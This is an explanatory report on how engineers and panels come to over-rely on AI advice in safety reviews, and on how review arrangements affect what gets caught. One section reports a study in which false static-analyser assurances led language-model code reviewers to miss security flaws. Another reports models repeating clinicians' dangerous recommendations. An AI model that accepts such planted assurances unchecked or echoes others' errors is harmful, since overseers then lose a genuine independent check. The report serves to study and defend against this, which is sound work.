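Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested how people inspect when a machine has inspected first. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. About half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The researchers had prepared the marks themselves, which were complete for the first 240 images but omitted five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

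People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered about the same area of each board, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of how hard they had tried. Cymek and her co-authors suggest that the robot's partners kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. Similarly, some students in the Berlin process-plant experiments opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

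In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use the term "algorithmic loafing" for when people follow a machine's recommendation because they are reluctant to think it through. That description does not fit the circuit-board experiment very well. The participants searched almost every board in full, so a supervisor watching them would have seen nothing wrong.

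The robot still helped overall. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed about 19. People working with the robot missed only 1.7, assuming they left its correct marks in place. If they had been as attentive as people working alone, they would have missed about 0.8, so the loss of attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects. This calculation counts every defect equally. The loss matters much more if the defects a machine misses are also the most dangerous ones, as they could be in a safety analysis.

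### Groups that use AI advice

Reviewers on a panel also talk to each other, and discussion could expose bad advice or spread it. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used an AI system to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups' decisions were fairer by one measure, which compared accuracy across different kinds of defendant. But groups can rely on AI too much, according to the summary of Chiang's work in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The groups in Chiang's study were also willing to give the AI more credit when their decisions were correct.

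An engineer who disagrees with an AI finding can often check a drawing or other document, but the groups predicting crime had no document that could settle the question. The result is still a reason not to treat a panel's discussion as a check on the AI. If everyone starts from the same advice, discussing it may mostly make them more confident in it.

### AI as a devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is about to decide, so that members have to defend their reasons. When a person takes this role, colleagues may discount the objections because they were assigned, and the person can become unpopular for continuing to object. An AI system has no standing in the group to lose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, proposed giving the role to a language model so that groups would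 make better use of AI advice.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tried a similar idea with 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could supposedly decide whether the junior received a bonus. In an online chat, the groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to choose. The seniors were told to value stability, and the junior had reasons to prefer a bolder choice. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o summarised the emerging consensus and posted a polite counterargument about every eight messages.

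When the AI took part, participants were more satisfied with the discussion (5.55 out of 7, compared with 5.10) and with the decision (5.89, compared with 5.31). They did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. Juniors' scores for this rose from 3.67 to 4.08, which could easily be chance in a group of 12, and remained far below the seniors' scores of about 6.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of a safety review because a panel could enjoy a discussion with an AI, feel that it had considered every objection, and still approve the faulty alarm. The experiment's two tasks had no correct answer, so it could not measure whether the groups made better decisions. A useful test would give panels a design with deliberately added faults and count how many they caught with and without the AI's objections.

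The experiment also did not compare the AI with a person who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent is likely to be more useful because engineers object more often when something is wrong, so an engineer's objection is some evidence of a fault even before anyone investigates it. An AI system that objects after every eight messages does so whether or not the design is sound, so the timing of its objection is no evidence of a fault and only the content can help. A specific question such as "What happens when the power returns?" can help if somebody checks, even if no doubt prompted it. Asking whether the team has "considered alternative perspectives" does not help the panel.

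In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues describe a version of the tool that could pass on group members' real objections. A junior member sends a doubt privately to the AI, which rewords it and presents it to the group as its own. This might have helped before the Challenger launch, when nobody on the teleconference answered the final request for disagreement. The paper describes the system's design but reports no test of it.

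The design also has a weakness for safety work, because the panel cannot tell an engineer's real concern from the counterarguments the AI makes up when nobody sends a private message. People who have dismissed the AI's last ten objections may dismiss the eleventh, even if it came from the only engineer who had read the electrical drawings. They also cannot ask that engineer for the evidence. An organisation could reduce the problem by marking which messages came from a person without naming the sender, though in a team of six the others could probably guess who it was.

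### Panels of several AIs

Asking several AI systems is much cheaper than adding engineers to a panel. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from different numbers of AIs. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanation that came with its advice.

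With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, but did not change significantly for reoffending. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. When the five split three to two, seeing their advice did not significantly improve people's answers.

The amount of agreement among the advisers had a larger effect than their number. In the groups with three advisers, Tsuchiya and Baba looked at the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advisers' majority:

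| Subject | Advisers | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split two to one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split two to one | 37% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser made people much better at resisting wrong advice, but also much worse at accepting correct advice. Across all these disagreements, their accuracy was slightly higher with unanimous advice for income (57% compared with 51%), with no significant difference for the other two subjects. The dissent mostly made people more reluctant to change their minds, and did little to help them tell good advice from bad. Dissent could still be worthwhile on a safety panel if it stops the panel from dropping a real concern, but someone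 would have to follow it up to get the full benefit.

Following a unanimous panel is quite reasonable if the advisers are independent. Suppose that each is right 70% of the time on a question where yes and no are equally likely. The chance that three independent advisers who agree are right is

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%.

If the three models always give the same answer, their agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 70%. A reviewer who sees three green ticks cannot tell which situation applies, because the models' reports don't show how their errors are related.

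### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the study of more than 350 models that Tan cites, measured this using two large datasets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For pairs of models, the researchers took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two models had chosen the same wrong option. Looking only at errors matters because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

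If two models each choose a wrong answer at random on a four-option question, they will choose the same one a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially on their errors, and the more accurate models agreed more with each other. Bradley (*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, 2024) also found that models' wrong answers were systematically related, and grouped the models by how similar their errors were.

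Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong options are tempting to people too. The measure also uses only questions that both models got wrong, while a panel mainly wants to know how often two checkers will miss the same fault. Multiple-choice results can't show how often that would happen in a HAZOP, but they make it unsafe to assume that two models are independent just because different companies built them.

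An organisation that uses the top two models on a leaderboard as its AI checkers may catch fewer faults than if it paired the top model with a weaker checker that misses different faults. Suppose the top model misses 10% of faults. Adding an equally good model that misses half of those same faults leaves 5% undetected. Adding a weaker checker that misses 20% of faults, independently of the first, leaves only 2%. The weaker checker could be conventional software that compares drawings, or an engineer who works from different documents. To choose between the candidates, the organisation would need to test them and the top model on the same deliberately planted faults, then count how many each candidate misses that the top model also misses.

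Copies of one model given different roles, such as "electrical engineer" and "safety regulator", are likely to be even less independent. They may ask different questions, which can be useful, but if the model has misread a valve symbol on the drawing, all of the copies may misread it. They also cannot find the shared power supply without the electrical drawings, so different inputs may help more than different roles.

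### AI reviewers that accept a tool's all-clear

AI reviewers can also lose their independence by reading each other's results or the output of other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with language models that checked code for security flaws. The models received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each test used a function with a real flaw and the repaired version of that function.

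Some of the notes were deliberately false. A false assurance said that the code contained a safety check when it did not, and cited a line number. A false alarm said that a check was missing when it was there. The model had the code, so it could have disproved either note by reading the relevant lines. Liu and Gao compared these results with those for true notes about the same operations, to separate the effect of a false note from the effect of having any note.

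The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. In a later test on seven other models, false assurances reduced detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them. False alarms did not have a similar effect on deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions when the notes were true and 79% when they contained a false alarm. Apparently, a note about a missing check led the model to look for the check and find it, while a note that everything was in order did not prompt it to look.

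The students in the crew experiment had the opposite weakness, since they followed more than half of the wrong instructions and missed fewer than a third of the unannounced events. The comparison is loose because the students' aid gave no alert about those events but also never indicated that all was well. Still, it suggests that AI and human reviewers may complement each other in some respects.

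Two of the four models in the initial tests showed no harm from false assurances, but both flagged most functions as flawed regardless of the notes. One cleared only 31% of the repaired functions even when its notes were true. A model that flags nearly everything is hard to mislead into missing a flaw, but it would give a panel too many false alarms. The study also tested functions in isolation and used models from four Chinese companies, so other models might behave differently.

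Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. An instruction to treat assurances as claims that needed checking raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain did not recur on new data. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate request, then show in the final review which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this method raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

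The same failure could easily happen with the invented reactor. Suppose a drawing-checking program misreads instrument diagram 07 and reports that the high-temperature alarm is independent of the cooling-valve controller. An AI reviewer accepts that report and marks the safeguard as adequate. The panel then sees two all-clears, although only one system has looked at the drawing, and it misread it. For a real second check, the AI reviewer would have to receive the drawing without the program's report, or independently trace the signal line from the thermometer before accepting the report. This matters most for the safeguards column of a HAZOP table, because nearly every entry there is an assurance that some protection exists and works.

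## Should engineers see the AI's analysis before or after making their own?

Engineers should usually write at least a short analysis of their own before they see the AI's, especially for severe hazards. People who decide first follow wrong advice less often, but they also ignore right advice more often, so the overall effect in experiments has ranged from a clear benefit to a slight harm. Showing the AI's analysis first is reasonable when the AI is clearly better than the reviewers or when they have very little time. Nobody seems to have compared the two orders with safety engineers, and the strongest claims about order come from a mathematical model whose inputs are guesses.

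### Four ways an AI draft could narrow a review

Siddique proposed the model in March 2026. It concerns issues that the AI's draft leaves out, such as the power-cut hazard in the invented reactor, and it describes four ways the draft could stop an engineer from finding them:

- The draft frames the problem. If it lists hazards component by component, an engineer is less likely to think of one that arises because the pump and the stirrer share a power supply. Siddique assumes that engineers can still easily think of 80% of the possible failures.
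- Checking the AI's entries uses up most of the effort. Siddique assumes that this takes 70%, which leaves 30% for finding what is missing.
- Engineers doubt a hazard that the AI did not list. Siddique assumes that they keep 70% of such findings.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule. Cutting 40 hours to 24 leaves 60% of the time, and Siddique assumes that the engineer's ability to find issues falls in proportion.

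Multiplying these factors gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10. An engineer who normally finds 85% of all issues would then find fewer than 9% of the issues the AI missed.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. Without the AI prediction, the history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most valuable. With the prediction, the history helped least in those cases. A good AI reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the history's benefit fell by about 2.6 times as much as the researchers' statistical model could justify. The radiologists worked just as actively but paid less attention to the history. An engineer who knows that the night shift silences the high-temperature alarm could likewise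 neglect that knowledge when the AI's draft doesn't mention it.

### Four working arrangements

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work between an AI and the engineers. In the worked example, one engineer working alone finds 85% of the real issues (*H* = 0.85) and the AI finds 65% (*A* = 0.65).

In the first arrangement, which Siddique considers the default today, the AI drafts the analysis and engineers review it. The expected share of issues found is

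*A* + (1 − *A*) × [1 − (1 − *r* × *t* × *H*)^*k*],

where *r* combines framing, attention and doubt (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168), *t* is the effect of the shorter schedule (0.6) and *k* is the number of reviewers. The team keeps everything the AI found and adds whatever the reviewers find among the rest. One reviewer adds only three percentage points, so the result is 68%, well below the 85% that the engineer would have found alone.

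In the second arrangement, engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges their lists. The share found is

1 − *ρ* × *s* − (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − *H*)^*k* × (1 − *A*).

Here *ρ* is the share of issues that everybody finds or everybody misses (0.3), and *s* is the share of those that everybody misses (0.4), so everybody misses 12% of all issues. With three engineers, the result is 88%.

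The third arrangement limits the AI to clerical work, such as formatting, filling in templates and cross-referencing standards. The share found is

*H* × (1 − *ε* × *δ*),

where *ε* is the chance that work labelled clerical turns out to need judgement (0.03), and *δ* is the share of issues that this affects (0.5). The result is 84%, slightly below the engineer alone, but Siddique estimates that the clerical work takes 30% less time.

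In the fourth arrangement, an engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing. The share found is

*H* + (1 − *H*) × *a* × (1 − *v*) × *A*,

where *a* is the share of the AI's correct suggestions that the engineer accepts (0.7), and *v* is how far the engineer's list narrows the AI's own search (0.3). This gives 90%, the best of the four results. Siddique cites a tool by Shentu and Trapp that already works in much this way, suggesting further causes for fault trees that people have drawn.

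### Testing the model

Siddique acknowledges that the inputs are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. Some results also need corrections or fairer comparisons.

The most important correction concerns how good the AI must be before AI-first work matches one engineer alone. With one reviewer, the first formula rearranges to

*A* ≥ *H* × (1 − *r* × *t*) ÷ (1 − *r* × *t* × *H*).

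With Siddique's own numbers, the threshold is 0.764 ÷ 0.914 ≈ 0.84, but the paper gives 0.74. If the AI found 74% of issues, the team would find only about 76%. An organisation that relied on the published threshold could therefore adopt a process that does harm, according to the model.

The 88% for separate analyses comes from three engineers and an AI, but the figure it is compared with comes from one engineer, so the three-point difference doesn't measure the gain from using AI. Without the AI's term, the formula gives 87.8% for three engineers, so the AI adds almost nothing. One engineer and an AI working separately find 84%.

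That 84% looks worse than the engineer alone, but this comparison is unfair to the AI. Only the second formula includes issues that nobody can find. If the same 12% is out of reach in every arrangement, the engineer alone finds 78%, not 85%. The last column of this table gives every arrangement one engineer, full working time and the same blind spots:

| Arrangement | Siddique's result | On equal terms |
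|---|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% | 78% |
| AI first | 68% | 67% |
| Separate analyses, then merged | 88% | 84% |
| AI for clerical work only | 84% | 76% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 90% | 81% |

AI-first work still comes last, but separate analyses now do better than engineer-first work. Most of that advantage comes from assuming that the lead analyst keeps every correct AI finding, while the engineer in engineer-first work rejects 30% of them. If the lead analyst also rejected 30%, separate analyses would find 82%. The model therefore gives little reason to prefer either of these two arrangements over the other.

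Time pressure matters much more. Siddique assumes full time for the engineer's first analysis in the 90% figure, but a shortened schedule in the 68% figure for AI-first work. If time pressure makes the engineer's first analysis 15% less effective, the original formula gives 81%. A 40% loss, as in the AI-first example, gives 67%, slightly worse than AI-first. Once the loss passes about 8%, the AI's suggestions no longer offset it. A manager who adopts engineer-first review and then shortens the schedule because "the AI will catch the rest" could easily lose the whole benefit.

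However, an engineer under that much pressure would find only 51% without AI. If the deadline can't move, showing the engineer the AI's analysis first is still much better than using no AI.

The model also assumes that engineers recognise and remove every false AI finding, and its measure of quality counts only real issues found. As the HAZOP tests showed, a draft can contain many invalid rows. Rejecting them takes time that the engineer could have spent searching, and accepting them could lead to a harmful design change. The assumption therefore makes every arrangement that uses the AI's findings look better than it would be in practice.

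The number that matters most is how much of their normal ability engineers keep when they look for issues the AI has missed. AI-first work does no harm if that share is at least

(*H* − *A*) ÷ (*H* × (1 − *A*)),

which is 67% in Siddique's example. Siddique's assumptions put it at 10%, but the experiments on automated aids suggest much higher figures. Compared with people working without automation, those who inspected circuit boards after a robot kept 79% of their ability to find what it had missed, and the students in Skitka's flight simulation kept about 61%. At 79%, AI-first work in Siddique's example would find 88% of issues, and at 61% it would find 83%, compared with 85% for the engineer alone.

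Those participants were searching a board or a few gauges in front of them. An engineer looking for the power-cut hazard has to think of opening the electrical drawings, so an AI draft might well reduce the chance of finding it by more than in the experiments. But a fall to 10% would be far larger than any they have found. An organisation could measure the effect on its own engineers by removing known hazards from an AI draft and comparing how many of them engineers find with and without the draft.

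Siddique's qualitative argument holds up better under these tests than the numbers do. If reviewers mostly check what an AI has written, the quality of the result depends mainly on the AI. Using three reviewers raises the AI-first result only from 68% to 73%, and even that gain assumes they think independently after reading the same draft. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, a small exploratory study by Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), ten students who could use a language model gave more accurate answers than eleven who could not, but their answers were also more similar. All the students with a model matched one defence to the same type of attack, compared with 55% of those without.

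### Experiments on deciding first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on making people think before they take advice. 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

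When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The designs that made people think raised this to 27%, but people with no AI were right 49% of the time. Across all questions, the two kinds of design did about equally well (57% and 56%), so a loss when the AI was right offset the gain when it was wrong.

The three designs that made people think did not differ significantly from one another. Siddique cites this experiment in support of separate analyses, but it doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The participants were also ordinary people recruited online, so experts might behave differently.

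*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the X-ray, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The clearest comparison uses the findings on which expert labels were most reliable:

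| | AI shown immediately | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Deciding first gave no overall benefit because the AI was usually right. Accuracy across all findings was 90% for those who decided first and 91% for the others, while the AI alone scored 94%.

Radiologists who decided first changed their minds on only 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI. Many of the AI's flags were false, so this figure doesn't directly measure Siddique's *a*, the share of correct suggestions that people accept. But if engineers accepted only 5% of correct suggestions, those who did their own analysis first in Siddique's example would find 85.3% of issues, hardly more than without AI.

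Two other studies favour showing people the AI's analysis after they have made their own. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it with the patient's information, and better at telling correct advice from incorrect. The researchers attribute this to the physicians using the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasoning. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people counted brief arousals in sleep recordings. Using AI as a later quality check improved their counts about four times as much as having it from the start, although the timing made no significant difference to how well they identified individual events.

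A randomised trial of 70 physicians, however, slightly favours showing the AI's analysis first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while those who wrote their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterwards. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

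Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the physicians who decided first often changed their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This may be because their AI compared its list of diagnoses with theirs and criticised each one, while the radiologists saw only flags and confidence figures. If so, a panel that decides first should receive a list of disagreements with reasons. With a second complete worksheet, the engineers would have to find the differences themselves.

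The mixed results partly reflect how good the AI was in each experiment. Deciding first makes reviewers less influenced by the AI, which helps when it is often wrong but does more harm than good when it is nearly always right. Deciding first therefore makes most sense where an AI's mistake would be much worse than missing out on its good advice. Even there, the evidence is uneven, because the AI's flags hardly influenced the veterinary radiologists on life-threatening findings, where 67% agreed with a flag they saw immediately and 65% agreed after deciding first. This may mean that experts already think for themselves when the stakes are high, though the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the results.

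### When the AI copies the engineer

If the engineer goes first, the risk is reversed, and the AI may adopt the engineer's mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases where it went first, its list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time, compared with 48% when it received the physician's answers along with the case. A physician who took that agreement as confirmation would have been misled, because the AI had already seen the answers.

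*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how a clinician's notes affect the diagnoses listed by 21 versions and settings of eight AI models. Each received 61 published medical cases, sometimes with notes from a simulated clinician whose list omitted the correct diagnosis. This resembles Siddique's fourth formula, in which the AI looks for something the engineer has missed. On average, the misleading notes reduced the share of cases in which the AI listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and about zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

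Siddique's assumption that the engineer's list narrows the AI's search by 30% therefore looks too pessimistic for strong models. GPT-5 with more reasoning lost between 2% and 5% of its normal success rate. Using 5% instead of 30% in the formula raises the engineer-first result only from 90% to 91%.

Copied errors can do more harm than missed diagnoses. The simulated clinicians also recommended some dangerous next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the ones experts had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. If an engineer writes that the high-temperature alarm is an adequate safeguard and the AI repeats it, the panel appears to have two opinions, although only the engineer has made a judgement.

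The simplest way to keep the engineer's list from influencing the AI is to give the AI the drawings in a separate session, without the list, and compare the results afterwards. If the AI has to see the list, it helps to tell it how unsure the engineer is. Lopez and colleagues found that stating the clinician's uncertainty recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good notes in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

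### Trials with engineers

The closest trial with engineers concerns software. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 professional developers review small programs containing seeded faults. They asked each developer for three reviews: one without help, one starting from a ChatGPT review and one starting from a review that listed every seeded fault. The researchers wrote the reviews listing every fault themselves, but told the developers that a machine had produced them. The analysis covers 72 reviews, fewer than three per developer.

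The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, and mostly looked at the parts of the code that the review pointed to. This supports Siddique's claim about attention. The developers found more minor issues than those working without help, but did not find more of the serious ones. They also saved no time, even with the complete review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

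The trial gives less support to Siddique's prediction of a large loss. Developers who started from the AI's review found no more of the serious faults, but the researchers did not report that they found fewer. The programs had at most about 500 lines, so a developer could read the whole program whatever the AI pointed to. In a chemical plant with hundreds of drawings, an AI draft could much more easily steer an engineer's attention away from a fault. The trial also had no group that reviewed the code before seeing the AI's comments.

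Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, compared two ways of giving code reviewers AI help at the software company WirelessCar. Ten employees reviewed one code change with an AI summary and list of concerns at the start, and another with an assistant that answered only when asked. They generally preferred to see the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study did not measure how many faults the reviewers found, so it shows only which arrangement engineers are likely to accept.

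### The costs of deciding first

Deciding first added little time in the medical experiments. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in either order. The physicians took 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when they saw the AI's analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

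These figures do not carry over to a HAZOP, because the physicians had to write out a full answer in both arrangements. An engineer who starts from an AI draft can skip the writing, but a team that works first still has to do its whole analysis. In that case the AI adds a check without replacing any of the team's work, so it will not save the organisation time.

People also tend to dislike designs that make them think. In the meal experiment, participants rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Those who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that chooses the arrangement its reviewers prefer may choose the one that protects them least from the AI's mistakes. The designs that made participants think also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

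The veterinary radiologists who decided first found the AI less useful. Many of the people who scored sleep recordings wanted the AI from the start, although they did better when it came later. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, suggests that senior experts may also resist deciding first because advice that comes afterward makes any contradiction obvious, which they may feel as a threat to their authority. An engineer who has already defended an analysis to colleagues could find it especially hard to accept a correction from software.

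### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

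The result depended strongly on which was better:

| Better when working alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| People | *g* = 0.46 (gain) |
| AI | *g* = −0.54 (loss) |

In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

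The meta-analysis found gains when people were better than the AI, as the engineer is in Siddique's example. This seems to be evidence against the prediction that seeing the AI's analysis first makes a good engineer much worse, but about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between given options, such as two labels for a picture. People in such a task can still see the picture when the AI labels it wrongly, whereas an AI's hazard analysis can leave out a question altogether. The meta-analysis therefore provides a lot of evidence about how well people judge AI findings and very little about how well they notice missing ones.

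When an AI is better than people at a choice task, the two together do worse than the AI alone because people replace some of its right answers with wrong ones. This loss may not apply fully to hazard analysis, because a panel that merges the engineers' list of hazards with the AI's can keep everything on both. The panel loses a correct AI finding only if somebody deletes it, so a panel with a strong AI could let engineers add hazards freely but require evidence before they remove one.

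### The case for AI first

In Siddique's model, AI-first work does no harm if the AI alone finds more issues than the engineer alone, however little the engineer adds. With the worked example's values, AI-first work does better than engineer-first work once the AI finds about 91% of issues. The medical trial fits this case, since the AI alone scored at least as high as the physicians who used it, and the physicians who saw its analysis first made better final decisions.

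According to Epocrates' summary of an August 2026 JAMA article, Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone may soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than physicians, either working alone or controlling an AI. They call this "unsettling but ... probable". Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases.

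Researchers in medicine can establish that an AI is better because they can test it on cases with a known final diagnosis, but a team designing a new plant has no complete list of hazards to test against. The team can plant faults in an analysis and test whether the AI is better at finding them. This gives useful evidence about those kinds of fault, but not about unusual hazards that nobody thought to plant. Until an organisation has such evidence for its own kind of analysis, it shouldn't assume that a model's high scores in other fields make it safe for engineers to see the AI's analysis before making their own.

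An AI that presents its analysis first can also encourage reviewers to search beyond it. The STPA tool by Tetteh and colleagues has instructions to stop after each major section and ask the engineer what to add, remove or explain. It is also meant to name areas where it may have missed hazards. This could prompt engineers to look more for missing items, although an AI that has overlooked the electrical supply is unlikely to name it.

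Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of one for the whole project, which is sound advice even though the numbers are uncertain. For the invented reactor, engineers could list every way a runaway reaction might start while the AI works separately from the same drawings, and then compare the two lists. The AI could draft the rows on drip trays and drains first, because a missed issue there would do little harm. It could also format the final worksheet, as long as someone checks that it hasn't also decided which safeguards are adequate.

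## How can an organisation keep its reviewers able and willing to challenge the AI?

An organisation can make a named engineer accountable for each safety-critical judgement, give that engineer enough time to check it, run some reviews without the AI, and plant faults to measure how well reviewers catch them. Experiments give some support for personal accountability, but nobody seems to have tested protected review time or recorded dissent on panels that use AI. Laws and standards offer limited help so far because most cover AI inside a product rather than AI used to help review one.

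### How slow reviews go wrong

Most experiments on over-reliance lasted an hour or two, whereas a nuclear licensing review can take months or years. Stein argues that slow review is safer in some ways. Several layers of staff read the same application, and an engineer who has to justify a decision in writing has a reason to look at the evidence. But the justification is worth little if the engineer copied it from the AI.

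Stein expects any damage to be gradual. Reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right and start to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Staff who no longer do routine checks lose the skill to do them. When several people share a review, each may assume that someone else has checked the AI's output. A tool that was often wrong would be less dangerous in this respect, because the organisation would soon stop using it.

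His evidence comes mostly from medicine, aviation and the military. In one experiment he cites, trainee doctors' accuracy at reading electrocardiograms fell from 57% to 48% when they were given computer readings that were deliberately wrong. He also describes two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which Patriot missile operators shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. According to a later analysis, the causes were unwarranted trust in the system and training that had put too little emphasis on checking its classifications independently.

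The Patriot operators had far less time to decide than a licensing reviewer has, so the case supports Stein's argument about training and culture better than his argument about slow review. It is reasonable to predict that licensing reviewers will gradually become habituated, but direct evidence from nuclear review is still scarce and nobody has yet confirmed this.

Stein proposes five controls. A qualified reviewer should form a view on each safety-significant question before seeing the AI's conclusion, the AI's output should state its uncertainty, and every finding should link to its source. The other two controls, which address gradual decline, are regular reviews without AI and named responsibility backed by monitoring of how people check.

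### Making one person answerable

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students used an imperfect automated aid on simulated flights. They made fewer omission and commission errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. Mosier and colleagues held some of the pilots in their simulator experiment accountable, but this had no significant effect. The pilots may already have felt accountable, in which case the experimenters' demands would have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible.

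*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable. Just telling people that they are responsible may not be enough, however. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, this did not make people check a system's output more, but telling them about the system's errors did.

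Stein concludes that a personal sense of accountability protects people better than following a procedure does. The pilots' results fit this, but the students in the 2000 experiment improved even though their accountability came from the experimenters. What people are held accountable for probably matters a lot. Holding the students accountable for accuracy helped, but many organisations mostly hold reviewers accountable for finishing on time.

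A signature under "reviewed" also provides weak accountability, because it doesn't commit the signer to a particular judgement. For the invented reactor, the record could instead read: "I traced the high-temperature alarm on instrument diagram 07, revision C. It shares thermometer TT-101 with the valve controller, so I do not accept it as a safeguard." An engineer must open the drawing to write this under their own name, and anyone can check the statement later.

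The named engineer needs the time to check the finding and the authority to reject it, because without both, naming an engineer only determines who will be blamed if the finding is wrong.

### A survey of AI-written safety documents

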